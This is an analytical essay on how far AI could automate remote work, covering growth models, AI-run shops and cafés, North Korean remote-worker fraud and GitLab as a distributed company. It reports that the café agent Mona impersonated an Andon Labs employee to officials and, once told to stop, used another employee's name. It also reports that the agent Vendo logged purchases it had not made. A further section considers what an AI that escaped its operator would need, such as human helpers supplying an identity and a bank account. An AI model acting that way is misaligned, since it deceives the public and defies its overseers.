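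Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI illustrates the difference with two mechanized industries. Farming once accounted for most of GDP in many countries, but its share shrank as it became more productive, and it is now 1 to 2 percent of the US economy. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made textiles much cheaper to produce, and the industry's share of the economy grew. Automated remote work could follow either path. The textile example somewhat overstates the potential for growth, because Britain could sell its cloth abroad, while the world as a whole has no outside buyers.

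### Barnett's two scenarios

Barnett uses a standard production function, a formula that relates inputs to output:

Y = [aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work, and a is the weight of remote work, which he sets at 0.34 because 34 percent of O*NET tasks are remote. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). R and N both start at 1, so output also starts at 1.

In the pessimistic scenario the elasticity is 0.5, so r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As remote work grows without limit, 0.34/R falls toward zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to physical tasks. Out of every 100 workers, 17 then join the 66 who already do physical work, which raises N to 83/66, or about 1.26, and output to about 1.9 times its starting level. Barnett describes this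 as a doubling of GDP.

In the optimistic scenario the elasticity is 10, so r is 0.9. If remote work rises a thousandfold, R^r is about 501, the expression in brackets is about 171, and output is about 300 times its starting level. If remote work rises a hundredfold, output is about 31 times its starting level. Barnett thinks tens of billions of digital workers in data centers could provide an increase on this scale. He considers a tenfold expansion of the US economy probable, and a hundredfold one not out of the question. To expand tenfold within a decade, the economy would have to grow more than 25 percent a year.

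The table applies the formula to several elasticities, with a at 0.34 and no workers changing jobs.

| Elasticity | Output if remote work rises 10-fold | Output if remote work rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3.5 times | 241 times |
| 10 | 3.8 times | 303 times |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about three after a tenfold increase and about 250 after a thousandfold increase. Whether the true elasticity is above or below 1 matters far more than whether it is 4 or 10.

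### Grounds for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence is the 2020 lockdowns, when roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work and output fell by about 9 percent. He argues that output would have fallen much more if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes. When he fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of substitution of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

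The lockdowns probably did not measure this elasticity. An analyst who takes her laptop home does the same remote task in a different place. Her move doesn't change how much remote or physical work the economy does, so the small fall in output mostly shows that the location of such tasks matters little. The estimate is also probably too high, because the tasks that moved home were the easiest to move and government spending supported output.

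Barnett acknowledges that the same data could also mean that far more than a third of tasks can be done remotely, and that people normally go to the office for a small gain in productivity. He thinks his conclusion would still hold, because AI could then take over more tasks. This supports the direction of the effect he predicts but not its size. At an elasticity of 0.5, remote work would need a weight of 90 percent for an unlimited supply of it to raise output tenfold.

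His second piece of evidence comes from research on skilled and unskilled labor. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two, from 72 studies, found that most lay between 1 and 3. Correcting for publication bias suggested a value of about 4. Remote work tends to be skilled, but surgeons and many electricians are highly skilled and have to be on site, while data-entry clerks need less skill and can work remotely. The estimates also come from much smaller changes in the supply of skilled workers than a thousandfold increase.

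Barnett takes his lower figure of 0.5 from studies of food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. This is a reasonable guess, but the true value could be lower. Some estimates of how easily an industry can replace one purchased input with another are close to zero. A bakery, for example, cannot use more sugar to make up for missing flour.

### Accountants and bricklayers

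With a constant elasticity of 10, the formula gives a strange result when remote work grows a thousandfold. Output rises to about 303 times its starting level if everyone in physical work carries on, and still rises to about 302 times if N is set to zero, so that nobody does any physical work, including growing food and repairing power lines.

An elasticity can be accurate for small changes and badly wrong for large ones. A hypothetical economy has only two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers. Accounting firms need 75 units of remote work and 25 of physical work for every 100 units of output, and bricklaying firms need the reverse. Neither can change that mix much, but customers are almost indifferent between the two products, with an elasticity of 44. The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of the elasticities of customers and firms. It is about 10 if accounting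 starts with 34 percent of output.

Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of output, 34 from accountants and 66 from bricklayers. This takes 58 units of physical work (a quarter of 34 plus three quarters of 66). If remote work becomes unlimited, output is highest when all 58 units move into accounting, where each unit of output needs only a quarter of a unit of physical work. Output then stops growing at 58/0.25, or 232 units, about 2.3 times its original level. A formula that kept the elasticity at 10 would instead let output grow without limit.

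This invented example is generous in one respect, because it treats tax advice as a substitute for a house, which real customers would not. As cheap remote work spreads, the parts of production that cannot use more of it account for a growing share of costs, and the economy becomes less flexible than it first appeared. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from 2020, even if the elasticity was high that year.

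### Weak links and unlimited software

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. In its model, every task is a *weak link*, meaning that production requires it and a shortage of it limits total output. Output therefore stays finite even if some tasks are performed in infinite amounts.

If some set of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is those tasks' share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them and all other tasks. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent.

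Barnett's pessimistic scenario uses the same formula. With his weight of 34 percent instead of 2 percent, it gives 1/0.66, the same 1.5-fold increase as before. Jones and Tonetti get almost the same figure for all cognitive work. They reason that labor receives about two thirds of GDP and assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, which gives a share of one third.

| What becomes unlimited | Assumed share | Gain at elasticity 0.3 | Gain at elasticity 0.5 | Gain at elasticity 0.75 |
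|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labor (Jones and Tonetti) | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All remote tasks (Barnett) | 34% | 19% | 52% | 248% |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the difference between a 2 percent gain and a 52 percent gain comes entirely from the assumed share. The 2 percent figure is the gain from having unlimited amounts of today's software. An AI that could also do the work of lawyers, accountants and engineers would affect a much larger share, so a third is the better figure for a sufficiently skilled AI that can act only through a computer. Dingel and Neiman's data give a similar share, since teleworkable jobs earn 46 percent of wages, or about 31 percent of GDP if labor receives two thirds of GDP.

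The right elasticity is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, they estimate the gain from unlimited cognitive work at 18 percent, slightly less than their formula gives. They chose 0.3 based on studies of how easily capital replaces labor, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these values are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks.

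Jones has since used other values. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes an article in which he assumes that cognitive labor makes up 50 percent of inputs and finds that replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. Those figures imply an elasticity of 0.2, which is low enough to almost cancel out the effect of the larger share.

All of these gains are substantial by ordinary standards, though small compared with a 300-fold increase. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, so a 50 percent gain equals about 20 years of growth at that rate.

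### The falling income share of computers

Computers provide a historical test of the weak-link view. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share of income should have grown. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of business income paid to the owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent. Falling prices outweighed the increase in quantity, as expected when the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

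This is probably the best evidence against a very high elasticity, but it has limits. The share measures only what owners of the equipment earn, so a programmer's salary counts as labor income. The computers of the past 40 years also could not do whole assignments on their own. They greatly expanded capacity for steps such as arithmetic and storage, but people still had to decide what to calculate. If AI can make those decisions too, computing might replace other inputs more easily than it has so far.

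### Partial automation by 2030

Infinite productivity is a useful extreme case but not a forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models what partial automation of cognitive work might add by 2030. It assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and no rapid progress in robotics. It notes that published estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1.

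In their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the tasks in the economy, or about half of today's cognitive work, and more than doubles productivity on them. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

Unlike the calculations above, this model lets the stock of capital grow. In the extreme scenario, the amount produced from given labor and capital rises by only 13 percent, and much of the remaining gain comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. People would have to put up the buildings and install the machines within a few years. The model represents this effort only through a higher return on capital, so it may understate how much physical work the digital boom requires.

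In the extreme scenario, wages show that the scarce labor is in non-cognitive occupations. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations, such as construction and electrical work, is about 34 percent higher.

### Physical and intelligence sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which contains tasks that can be done virtually, and a physical sector, which contains everything else. The physical sector includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, which take a great deal of thought but also require someone to be physically present. This division closely fits an AI that can act only through a computer. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, wanted to turn the argument between AI experts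 and economists into one about measurable parameters.

One economic model treats the physical and intelligence sectors as complements, using an elasticity of substitution taken from research on capital and labor in manufacturing. If physical production is fixed, each increase in intelligence adds less output than the one before, an effect called *intelligence saturation*. For example, smarter controllers help a car factory waste less material and run faster, but its machines still have mechanical limits. Similarly, AI could write better teaching materials, but a teacher has to use them in a classroom.

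In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first because cheap intelligence makes everyone's work more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages instead rise while the intelligence sector is being automated and then level off. Kording and Marinescu chose several of the parameters for illustration, so the simulations are better evidence of what could happen than of how large the effects would be.

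If virtual products can readily replace physical ones, output grows much more, but wages fall more steeply in the later stages of automation. Anyone who expects AI to make the economy vastly larger therefore has a reason to worry about wages during the transition. With products this replaceable, further growth in AI can raise wages without limit once AI has taken over the whole intelligence sector.

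The argument that digital work saturates is convincing if physical technology stays fixed. A cook can make only so many dinners, however many recipes they have. But people have repeatedly used intelligence to change physical technology. Each farm worker feeds far more people than one did two centuries ago, partly because engineers designed tractors and scientists bred better seed. Much of that design work could be done at a computer today. The limit on what digital work can add therefore depends both on how much it can add while physical bottlenecks remain and on how quickly it can remove them.

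### Automating the weak links

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports this point. They estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Growth came from moving one weak link after another from people to machines. The estimate is fragile, and it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If automation actually happened half as fast as those judgments imply, the estimated advantage of machines over people almost disappears.

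A few tasks that still need people can sharply limit how much automation raises output. In one paper's model, if machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks and people must do the other 5 percent, output rises about 20-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold when it is 0.3. The paper's examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. People already do some of that negotiating by phone and email, so not all the tasks that limit output are physical.

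They also simulate an economy in which automation continues and speeds up research. If machines improve at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. No real economy could reach infinite income, so this result means only that human labor would no longer limit growth, though land, energy and materials still would.

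Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that even this model is too close to past experience. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that can grow through investment. And it assumes that either a machine or a person does each task, although an electrician with an AI assistant might rewire a building faster. These criticisms are fair, but Coey does not build the alternative model and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building one.

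A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor goes further, arguing that the elasticity between remote and physical work stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The post predicts that robots will match a typical human at general physical work around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The argument about elasticity is partly right, since the elasticity limits output only while physical work is scarce. But once physical work is no longer scarce, other inputs would become the weak links, and the post predicts that energy will be one of them. The date for robots is much more speculative, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

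Formal models support the general point but not the date. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth rises dramatically if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough to cause it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

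A digitally confined AI could operate capable robots over a network, which would let it do physical work without a person carrying out each task. But people and existing factories would have to build the first large fleets, and research on robots needs laboratories and test sites as well as designs. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks continue to hold research back, and find that even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They consider this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Until robots are common, a digitally confined AI would have to pay people to do physical work, and its own success in cognitive work would tend to raise their wages.

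## How a digitally confined AI differs from a remote worker

Estimates of what a digitally confined AI could do mostly rest on an inference from people. Accountants, programmers and support staff work from home, so an AI without a body could do the same work if it were skilled enough. Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent of jobs and Barnett's 34 percent of tasks are evidence about AI only as far as this inference holds. It needs three premises:

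- The work consists only of sending and receiving data.
- The employer needs only the output.
- Nothing else about the worker matters to anyone, including banks, courts and customers.

Much remote work consists only of data, but not all of it does. Some definitions include people who look after children at home, and people who also go to a workplace in the same week account for more than half of remote days in the United States. It is harder to check whether employers, banks and courts need anything besides the worker's output. Surveys of remote workers can't show this, because nearly everyone who answers them already has a legal name, a home address and a bank account.

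### What a remote worker brings besides output

A programmer who works from home for an insurance company sends it code, but she also gives it a name it can check against official records, an address where it can send a laptop, and an account where it can pay her. If she steals customer data, the company can sue her and the police can arrest her. She can also travel to meet her team in person.

A company can provide most of this to an AI it deploys, but an AI acting for itself, such as one that has escaped its operator's control, would have to get it elsewhere.

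| What a remote worker brings | An AI that a company deploys | An AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Uses the company's | Has none |
| Address | Uses the company's premises | Needs someone to receive mail and equipment |
| Bank account | Uses the company's, within set limits | Has none in its own name |
| Professional license | Works under a licensed employee, who signs | Has none |
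| Liability | Falls on the company | Leaves nobody to sue unless a person stands behind it |
| Body for occasional visits | The company sends an employee | Has to pay or persuade someone |
| Trust built in person | Relies on the company's staff and reputation | Has only what it can build by message and call |

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, provides good examples of this borrowing. Before its agent Luna took over a shop in the city, the company committed to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Andon Labs then gave Luna a budget of $100,000.

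Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and handed the café to an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona analyzed the lease, advertised jobs, rejected some applicants and hired two baristas. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that people still brew and serve the coffee, while the agent oversees almost everything else. But Andon Labs is the baristas' legal employer, and the café's website names the company Vectorview AB as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

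The legal employer also makes the final decision. In San Francisco, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

Public offices differ in how much proof of identity they require. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona obtained an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police website that did not require BankID, the country's main electronic ID. The police first sent the application back because Mona had included its own sketch of a street it had never seen. A human manager in another city would also have needed someone to describe the street, but would probably have asked a barista for a photograph. The mistake therefore seems due more to Mona's lack of skill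 than to its lack of a body.

In emails to the alcohol licensing office, Mona used the name of an Andon Labs employee. The agent said it did this because officials would reply faster to a human name. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it used another employee's name. Mona already had a company behind it, so this suggests a human name can be useful even where no rule requires one.

Some governments may soon make the borrowing more orderly. Estonia announced in June 2026 that it would give AI agents ID numbers, so that people can have an agent act for them without handing over their entire digital identity (Stan 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, argues that the plan only extends Estonia's existing system of delegated authority to agents acting on behalf of users, although some news coverage treated it as a grant of legal rights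 to AI. On that reading, the plan would help only AIs that act for a person.

### The North Korean prosecutions

The most useful evidence of how much these other things matter comes from skilled people who lacked them. For several years, North Korean programmers have posed as US residents to take remote jobs at American companies, bringing in money for their heavily sanctioned government. Many of them could evidently do the work, but they still needed people in the United States.

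In April 2026 the US government announced prison sentences of nine years for Kejia Wang and nearly eight for Zhenxing Wang, two Americans who had helped run such a scheme from about 2021 to October 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies and earned more than $5 million for North Korea. US residents kept hundreds of the employers' computers in their homes. The two men also set up companies with no staff or operations, whose bank accounts received the pay.

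Three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 had lent the workers their own identities. According to the Justice Department, two of them also appeared for drug tests in the workers' place. A drug test takes about an hour and is unrelated to writing software, but someone has to attend in person.

These cases are strong evidence against the premise that an employer needs only the output. The workers abroad supplied the output, while helpers and victims of identity theft supplied the name, the address, the bank account and sometimes a physical presence. An AI acting for itself would lack all of these. It would also lack some things that the North Koreans had, such as the ability to meet in person and personal ties that predated the scheme. Kejia Wang traveled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme in person, and the people he met included a former classmate.

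The help was cheap, however. In the April case, six US residents received nearly $700,000, or about 14 percent of the $5 million. The three men in Georgia received about $59,000 out of $1.28 million in salaries, or 5 percent. A man in Nashville who hosted laptops for at least four companies received $15,100 out of roughly $250,000, or 6 percent. If these figures are typical, a worker who lacks an identity and an address can rent them for a modest share of the pay. These payments understate the full burden, since the helpers also risked prison and may not have charged for that risk.

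It is less clear how far the North Korean cases apply to AI. They don't show that remote work in general requires a local helper, since a programmer in Poland can sign a contract with an American firm under her own name. The North Koreans needed a disguise because sanctions prevented companies from knowingly hiring them. An AI acting for itself would be in a similar position because the law gives it no way to sign an employment contract as itself.

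The cases also suggest that trust built in person matters less to employers than one might expect. More than 100 companies, including many of the largest in the country, gave network access to people using false identities. The employers seem to have relied on documents and a plausible address. But the court records don't include workers who failed to get hired because nobody would vouch for them, or any who succeeded without American helpers.

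Dependence on helpers also makes a scheme easier to disrupt. Investigators searched eight locations in three states in October 2024 and recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, the two people sentenced in May 2026 were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months. In April, eight other people indicted in the case that led to that month's sentences were still at large. An AI that relied on people in this way would face the same problem, because the police could arrest its helpers even if they could not find the AI.

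### Copies, speed and very small jobs

In other respects, an AI could do much more than a remote worker with the same skill. It does not sleep, so it can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, and it can write a page in seconds.

Working faster shortens only the part of a job that doesn't depend on other people. Suppose a contract takes a remote worker ten hours of drafting and five days of waiting for the other side's lawyer. An AI that drafts 100 times as fast saves almost ten hours but still waits five days. Mona could email a supplier at any time of night, but it missed the main wholesaler's order deadline five times and then had to pay extra to get groceries delivered at short notice. For one of these deliveries, at 5 a.m., a barista had to come in on his day off.

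Copying is probably the larger difference. A firm that wants 50 human bookkeepers has to find, check and train each one, while a firm that is happy with one AI bookkeeper can start 49 copies as soon as it can pay for the computing. One copy's track record is good evidence of how the others will perform. Copies also tend to share faults, so if one misreads a certain kind of invoice, the others probably will too, whereas human bookkeepers tend to make different mistakes.

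Agents do not yet handle many tasks at once very well. Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send requests to a purchasing agent called Vendo before a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and ordered everything the night before the event, though the goods arrived just in time. A separate copy could handle each request, but the copies would have to keep track of a shared budget and one another's orders, a coordination problem that human organizations also face.

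Copying an AI also doesn't create new legal identities. The scheme in the April case used about 80 identities to reach about 100 companies. At that ratio, a thousand copies seeking jobs at a thousand companies would need about 800 identities. A business that sells the same work as a service would need only one, because its customers contract with the business and don't ask who or what does each piece of work. An AI that a company deploys can therefore expand much more easily than one that has to pass as a series of employees.

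Estimates of remote work also leave out tasks that nobody hires a remote worker to do, because they rely on O*NET, which describes the tasks of existing occupations. Hiring takes advertising, interviews and training, so a task has to be fairly large to justify it. The owner of a small apartment building would not employ a person to check ten years of invoices against the contracts, or to answer tenants at three in the morning. An AI could do both for the cost of running it.

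An AI can also take over the digital part of an on-site job. Only 4 percent of jobs in hotels and restaurants are teleworkable by Dingel and Neiman's rules, yet Mona does much of what a café manager does. It has negotiated with suppliers and sold 300 prepaid coffees to a customer who wanted to give them away, and it manages the baristas through a messaging service at all hours. A human manager could have done this remotely, but a café that already pays a manager to work on site has little reason to split the job.

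The café took in over $4,000 in its first two weeks. Most days it now makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Andon Labs calls the café a controlled experiment, not a commercial venture. There is no matching café with a human manager, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor result is due to the AI and how much to the location, the novelty wearing off or the difficulty of selling coffee. The experiment shows that an agent can hold the position, but not that it can do the job well.

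### Hiring people for physical tasks

A digitally confined AI can get physical work done by paying a person to do it. It can describe the task, choose an applicant, send instructions, check some proof that the person did the work, and transfer the money, all through a computer.

Andon Labs describes a complete example in *Towards a happy future with AI employers*. The company asked its office agent, Bengt, to get a gym assembled, and Bengt succeeded. It found a worker online, telephoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a good review. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. The man had guessed from its voice that it was an AI, and he told the company afterward that he had no complaints. The example is a single job, reported by the agent's own developer.

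Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions another errand, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Neither task needed new institutions, since people have long hired handymen and couriers without meeting them.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was built for this purpose. Agents can post paid tasks on it through software, and people apply to do them. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but profiles are free to create and many may be idle.

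The number of tasks is far smaller than early reports suggested. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found only 303 public listings on February 20, while the site's home page showed a figure of 12,049. That was the total number of places across the 303 listings, since a single listing can seek hundreds of people to follow a social media account. Semafor's figure was probably also a count of places.

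Few of those listings led to any visible work, even though plenty of people were willing to do it. Only 14 required someone to be at a particular site. Of the 37 marked as completed, 35 showed that the poster had hired nobody. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and submitted proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel pickup that drew 30 applicants but remained incomplete.

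YeckehZaare (2026) reported a larger count in May in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, for which people read 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. About 48.5 percent involved physical action. This share is not directly comparable with the one from three months earlier, which was about a tenth as large, because the new definition was broader and included tasks that a person could do anywhere. Posters had already canceled 404 of the listings, or just over half. Two competing sites were nearly empty.

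It is also unclear how many posters were AI agents. Labels linked 72 of the 779 listings to an agent or bot, and these came from only 20 display names. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through software channels, but people can use those channels too. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which looks automated. Even a real agent usually works for a company or developer, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes, so most of this activity is probably people hiring people in a new way.

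An agent that cannot visit the site has to buy evidence along with the work. In the May count, posters asked for a photograph in 37 percent of listings, a video in 27 percent and proof of the worker's identity in 31 percent. Requests for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75 percent of listings labeled as coming from agents and 55 percent of those labeled human. YeckehZaare treats this gap as a hypothesis because few posters were involved. It would make sense, though, because a person who hires a cleaner can check the work in person.

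The law on such errands is unsettled. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists as an open question who is liable when an agent's instructions are unlawful or dangerous. It also warns that a series of harmless-looking tasks can add up to a harmful one. Workers may have little chance of noticing, since each sees only one task and may not know the client is software. In February, RentAHuman labeled 300 of its 303 listings as coming from a human.

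The RentAHuman results are weak evidence that an AI can't get physical work done. The site was new, and Bengt's gym and the convention's beer needed only an agent with money and a clear task. There is little evidence about work that is longer or more skilled than an errand. The main exceptions are the shop and the café, where the company behind the agent was the legal employer.

### Which way the errors run

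The share of work that people can do remotely is more likely to understate than overstate how much work is open to an AI that a company deploys. The company provides most of the legal standing and physical presence the AI lacks, at little extra cost. The share also leaves out very small jobs, the digital parts of on-site jobs and any physical work the AI commissions. It may still be too high for work where a client pays for a particular person's judgment or presence, and for licensed work, where someone qualified has to check and sign each piece. The share also doesn't measure whether the AI is skilled enough to do the work. As of July 2026, the best AI still failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

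For an AI acting for itself, the same share is probably much too high. Most remote jobs require a verifiable identity, which the AI cannot get by running more copies or working faster. It could still commission errands if it had money, but holding money also involves identity checks. One person willing to register a company, open an account and rent a room would supply most of what the AI lacks, although not a license or a reputation.

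## Companies that run without offices

A remote worker usually joins an organization that already has offices and colleagues who know one another. Some companies have no offices at all, so they are a test of whether a whole organization, and not only a job, can run through computers.

A *fully distributed company* has no office where its staff, including executives, regularly work. Hybrid companies, which keep offices but let people work at home on some days, are much more common.

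The definition covers only where employees work, so a company can meet it by paying others to do its physical work. For example, a shoe brand's 20 designers and marketers could all work from home while a contractor makes the shoes in a factory in Vietnam. The brand would still count as fully distributed. Every distributed company relies to some extent on outside suppliers for physical work.

### How GitLab works

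GitLab sells software that programming teams use to store, test and release their code. GitLab is unusually well documented because it publishes its internal handbook and, as a listed company, its audited accounts. In the handbook, it calls itself the world's largest all-remote company. It owns no offices, and even its executives do not meet in person every day.

GitLab had about 2,580 team members in 60 countries at the end of January 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Its revenue for the year rose 26 percent to $955 million, or about $370,000 per team member. It made a net loss of $56 million, although its operations brought in more cash than they used. About half of the 100 largest American companies are its customers.

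The staff has since shrunk while revenue has kept growing. In June, GitLab (2026) announced that it would cut about 350 jobs, or 14 percent of its full-time workforce, and leave 22 countries. If nothing else changes, it would then have roughly 2,200 people in 38 countries. EconoTimes' *GitLab Reports $293.61 Million in Q3 Revenue as Non-GAAP EPS Beats Estimate* (2026) puts revenue for the third fiscal quarter at $293.6 million, up 20 percent from a year earlier. GitLab now expects just under $1.16 billion for the full year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GitLab Q3 2027* (2026).

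GitLab makes many of its internal rules the way programmers change code. Someone who notices a problem proposes a handbook edit, called a merge request, which colleagues can discuss before anyone accepts it. Once the edit is accepted, GitLab announces it with a link to the exact words that changed. One such edit, GitLab's *Handbook Update*, deleted a ban on recording job interviews. It also substituted a short explanation for a table showing how the company employs people in each of 42 countries.

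GitLab's *Making Decisions* assigns each decision to one "directly responsible individual", who collects data and opinions and then decides, even if not everyone agrees. Colleagues have to accept that this person has listened to them but does not owe them an explanation. The company considers this drawback necessary for making decisions quickly.

Hiring also takes place online. GitLab's *All-Remote Hiring* recommends circulating recorded interviews so that people who missed one can comment later, and explains that the company saves money by paying local rates. But outsiders can imitate a hiring process in which nobody meets. In December 2025, GitLab (2025) warned that impostors were sending applicants convincing offer letters and video interview invitations, then asking them to pay for equipment. It advised applicants to check that the recruiter's email address ended in gitlab.com and that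 the job appeared on the company's own site. In much the same way, North Korean workers deceived the employers they applied to.

In a letter to staff in May 2026, GitLab's chief executive, Bill Staples, wrote that eight layers of management were too many for a company of its size and that handoffs between teams had slowed it down (GitLab, 2026). He also asked staff to use live conversation for speed and written communication for scale. Writing everything down evidently did not prevent ordinary bureaucracy at GitLab. Companies with offices have the same trouble, so it is hard to say how much of it comes from working remotely.

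The written record should make it easier for an AI to contribute, because much of the context it would need is already in the handbook and the discussions attached to each proposal. Staples plans to have AI agents automate reviews, approvals and handoffs inside the company. He has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, since GitLab sells software for managing such agents. The company warns investors that its handbook may be out of date or wrong because any team member can contribute to it.

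Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, is somewhat smaller, with roughly 1,500 employees after it cut 16 percent of its staff in April 2025. It is privately owned, so much less is known about its finances. Its hiring involved even less personal contact than GitLab's. Matt Mullenweg, its chief executive, wrote in a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* article that applicants did several weeks of paid trial work at $25 an hour. He then held the final interview by text chat, often without knowing the applicant's sex or ethnicity, so the company judged applicants on little besides their work.

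### What stays physical

GitLab's balance sheet shows how little equipment a distributed company needs to own. In April 2026 the company's property and equipment were worth $12.8 million, less than 1 percent of its $1.7 billion in assets. Cash and short-term investments made up about 80 percent of total assets.

But GitLab depends on a great deal of equipment that belongs to other companies. As of January 2026, it had committed to $228 million of purchases that it could not cancel, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its accounts. Of this, $131 million was for two suppliers of hosting infrastructure, about 11 times the value of all GitLab's physical assets. Customers who install the software on their own servers supply additional equipment.

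| What the company needs | Where GitLab gets it |
|---|---|
| Data centers | Rents capacity from hosting companies |
| An official address | Uses an agent in Wilmington, Delaware, who accepts legal papers |
| Desks, power and internet connections | Relies on its workers' homes |
| Meeting places | Brings teams together at hotels and event venues |
| Legal employers abroad | Has subsidiaries in 13 countries and hires through other firms elsewhere |
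| Somewhere to keep and receive money | Uses banks and card processors |
| A way to settle disputes | Depends on courts |

GitLab writes "Not Applicable" on the cover of its annual report, where companies give the address and telephone number of their head office. A footnote directs stockholders' letters to its agent in Wilmington or to an email address. American securities rules evidently allow a company worth billions of dollars to have no headquarters, provided that someone at a known address can accept legal papers if it is sued.

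A group of investors sued GitLab in a federal court in California over its statements about AI, and three stockholders brought related cases. All four cases ended in January 2026 without a judgment against the company. Lawyers can do nearly all the work in such cases by computer, but a judgment matters only because officials can enforce it against people and property.

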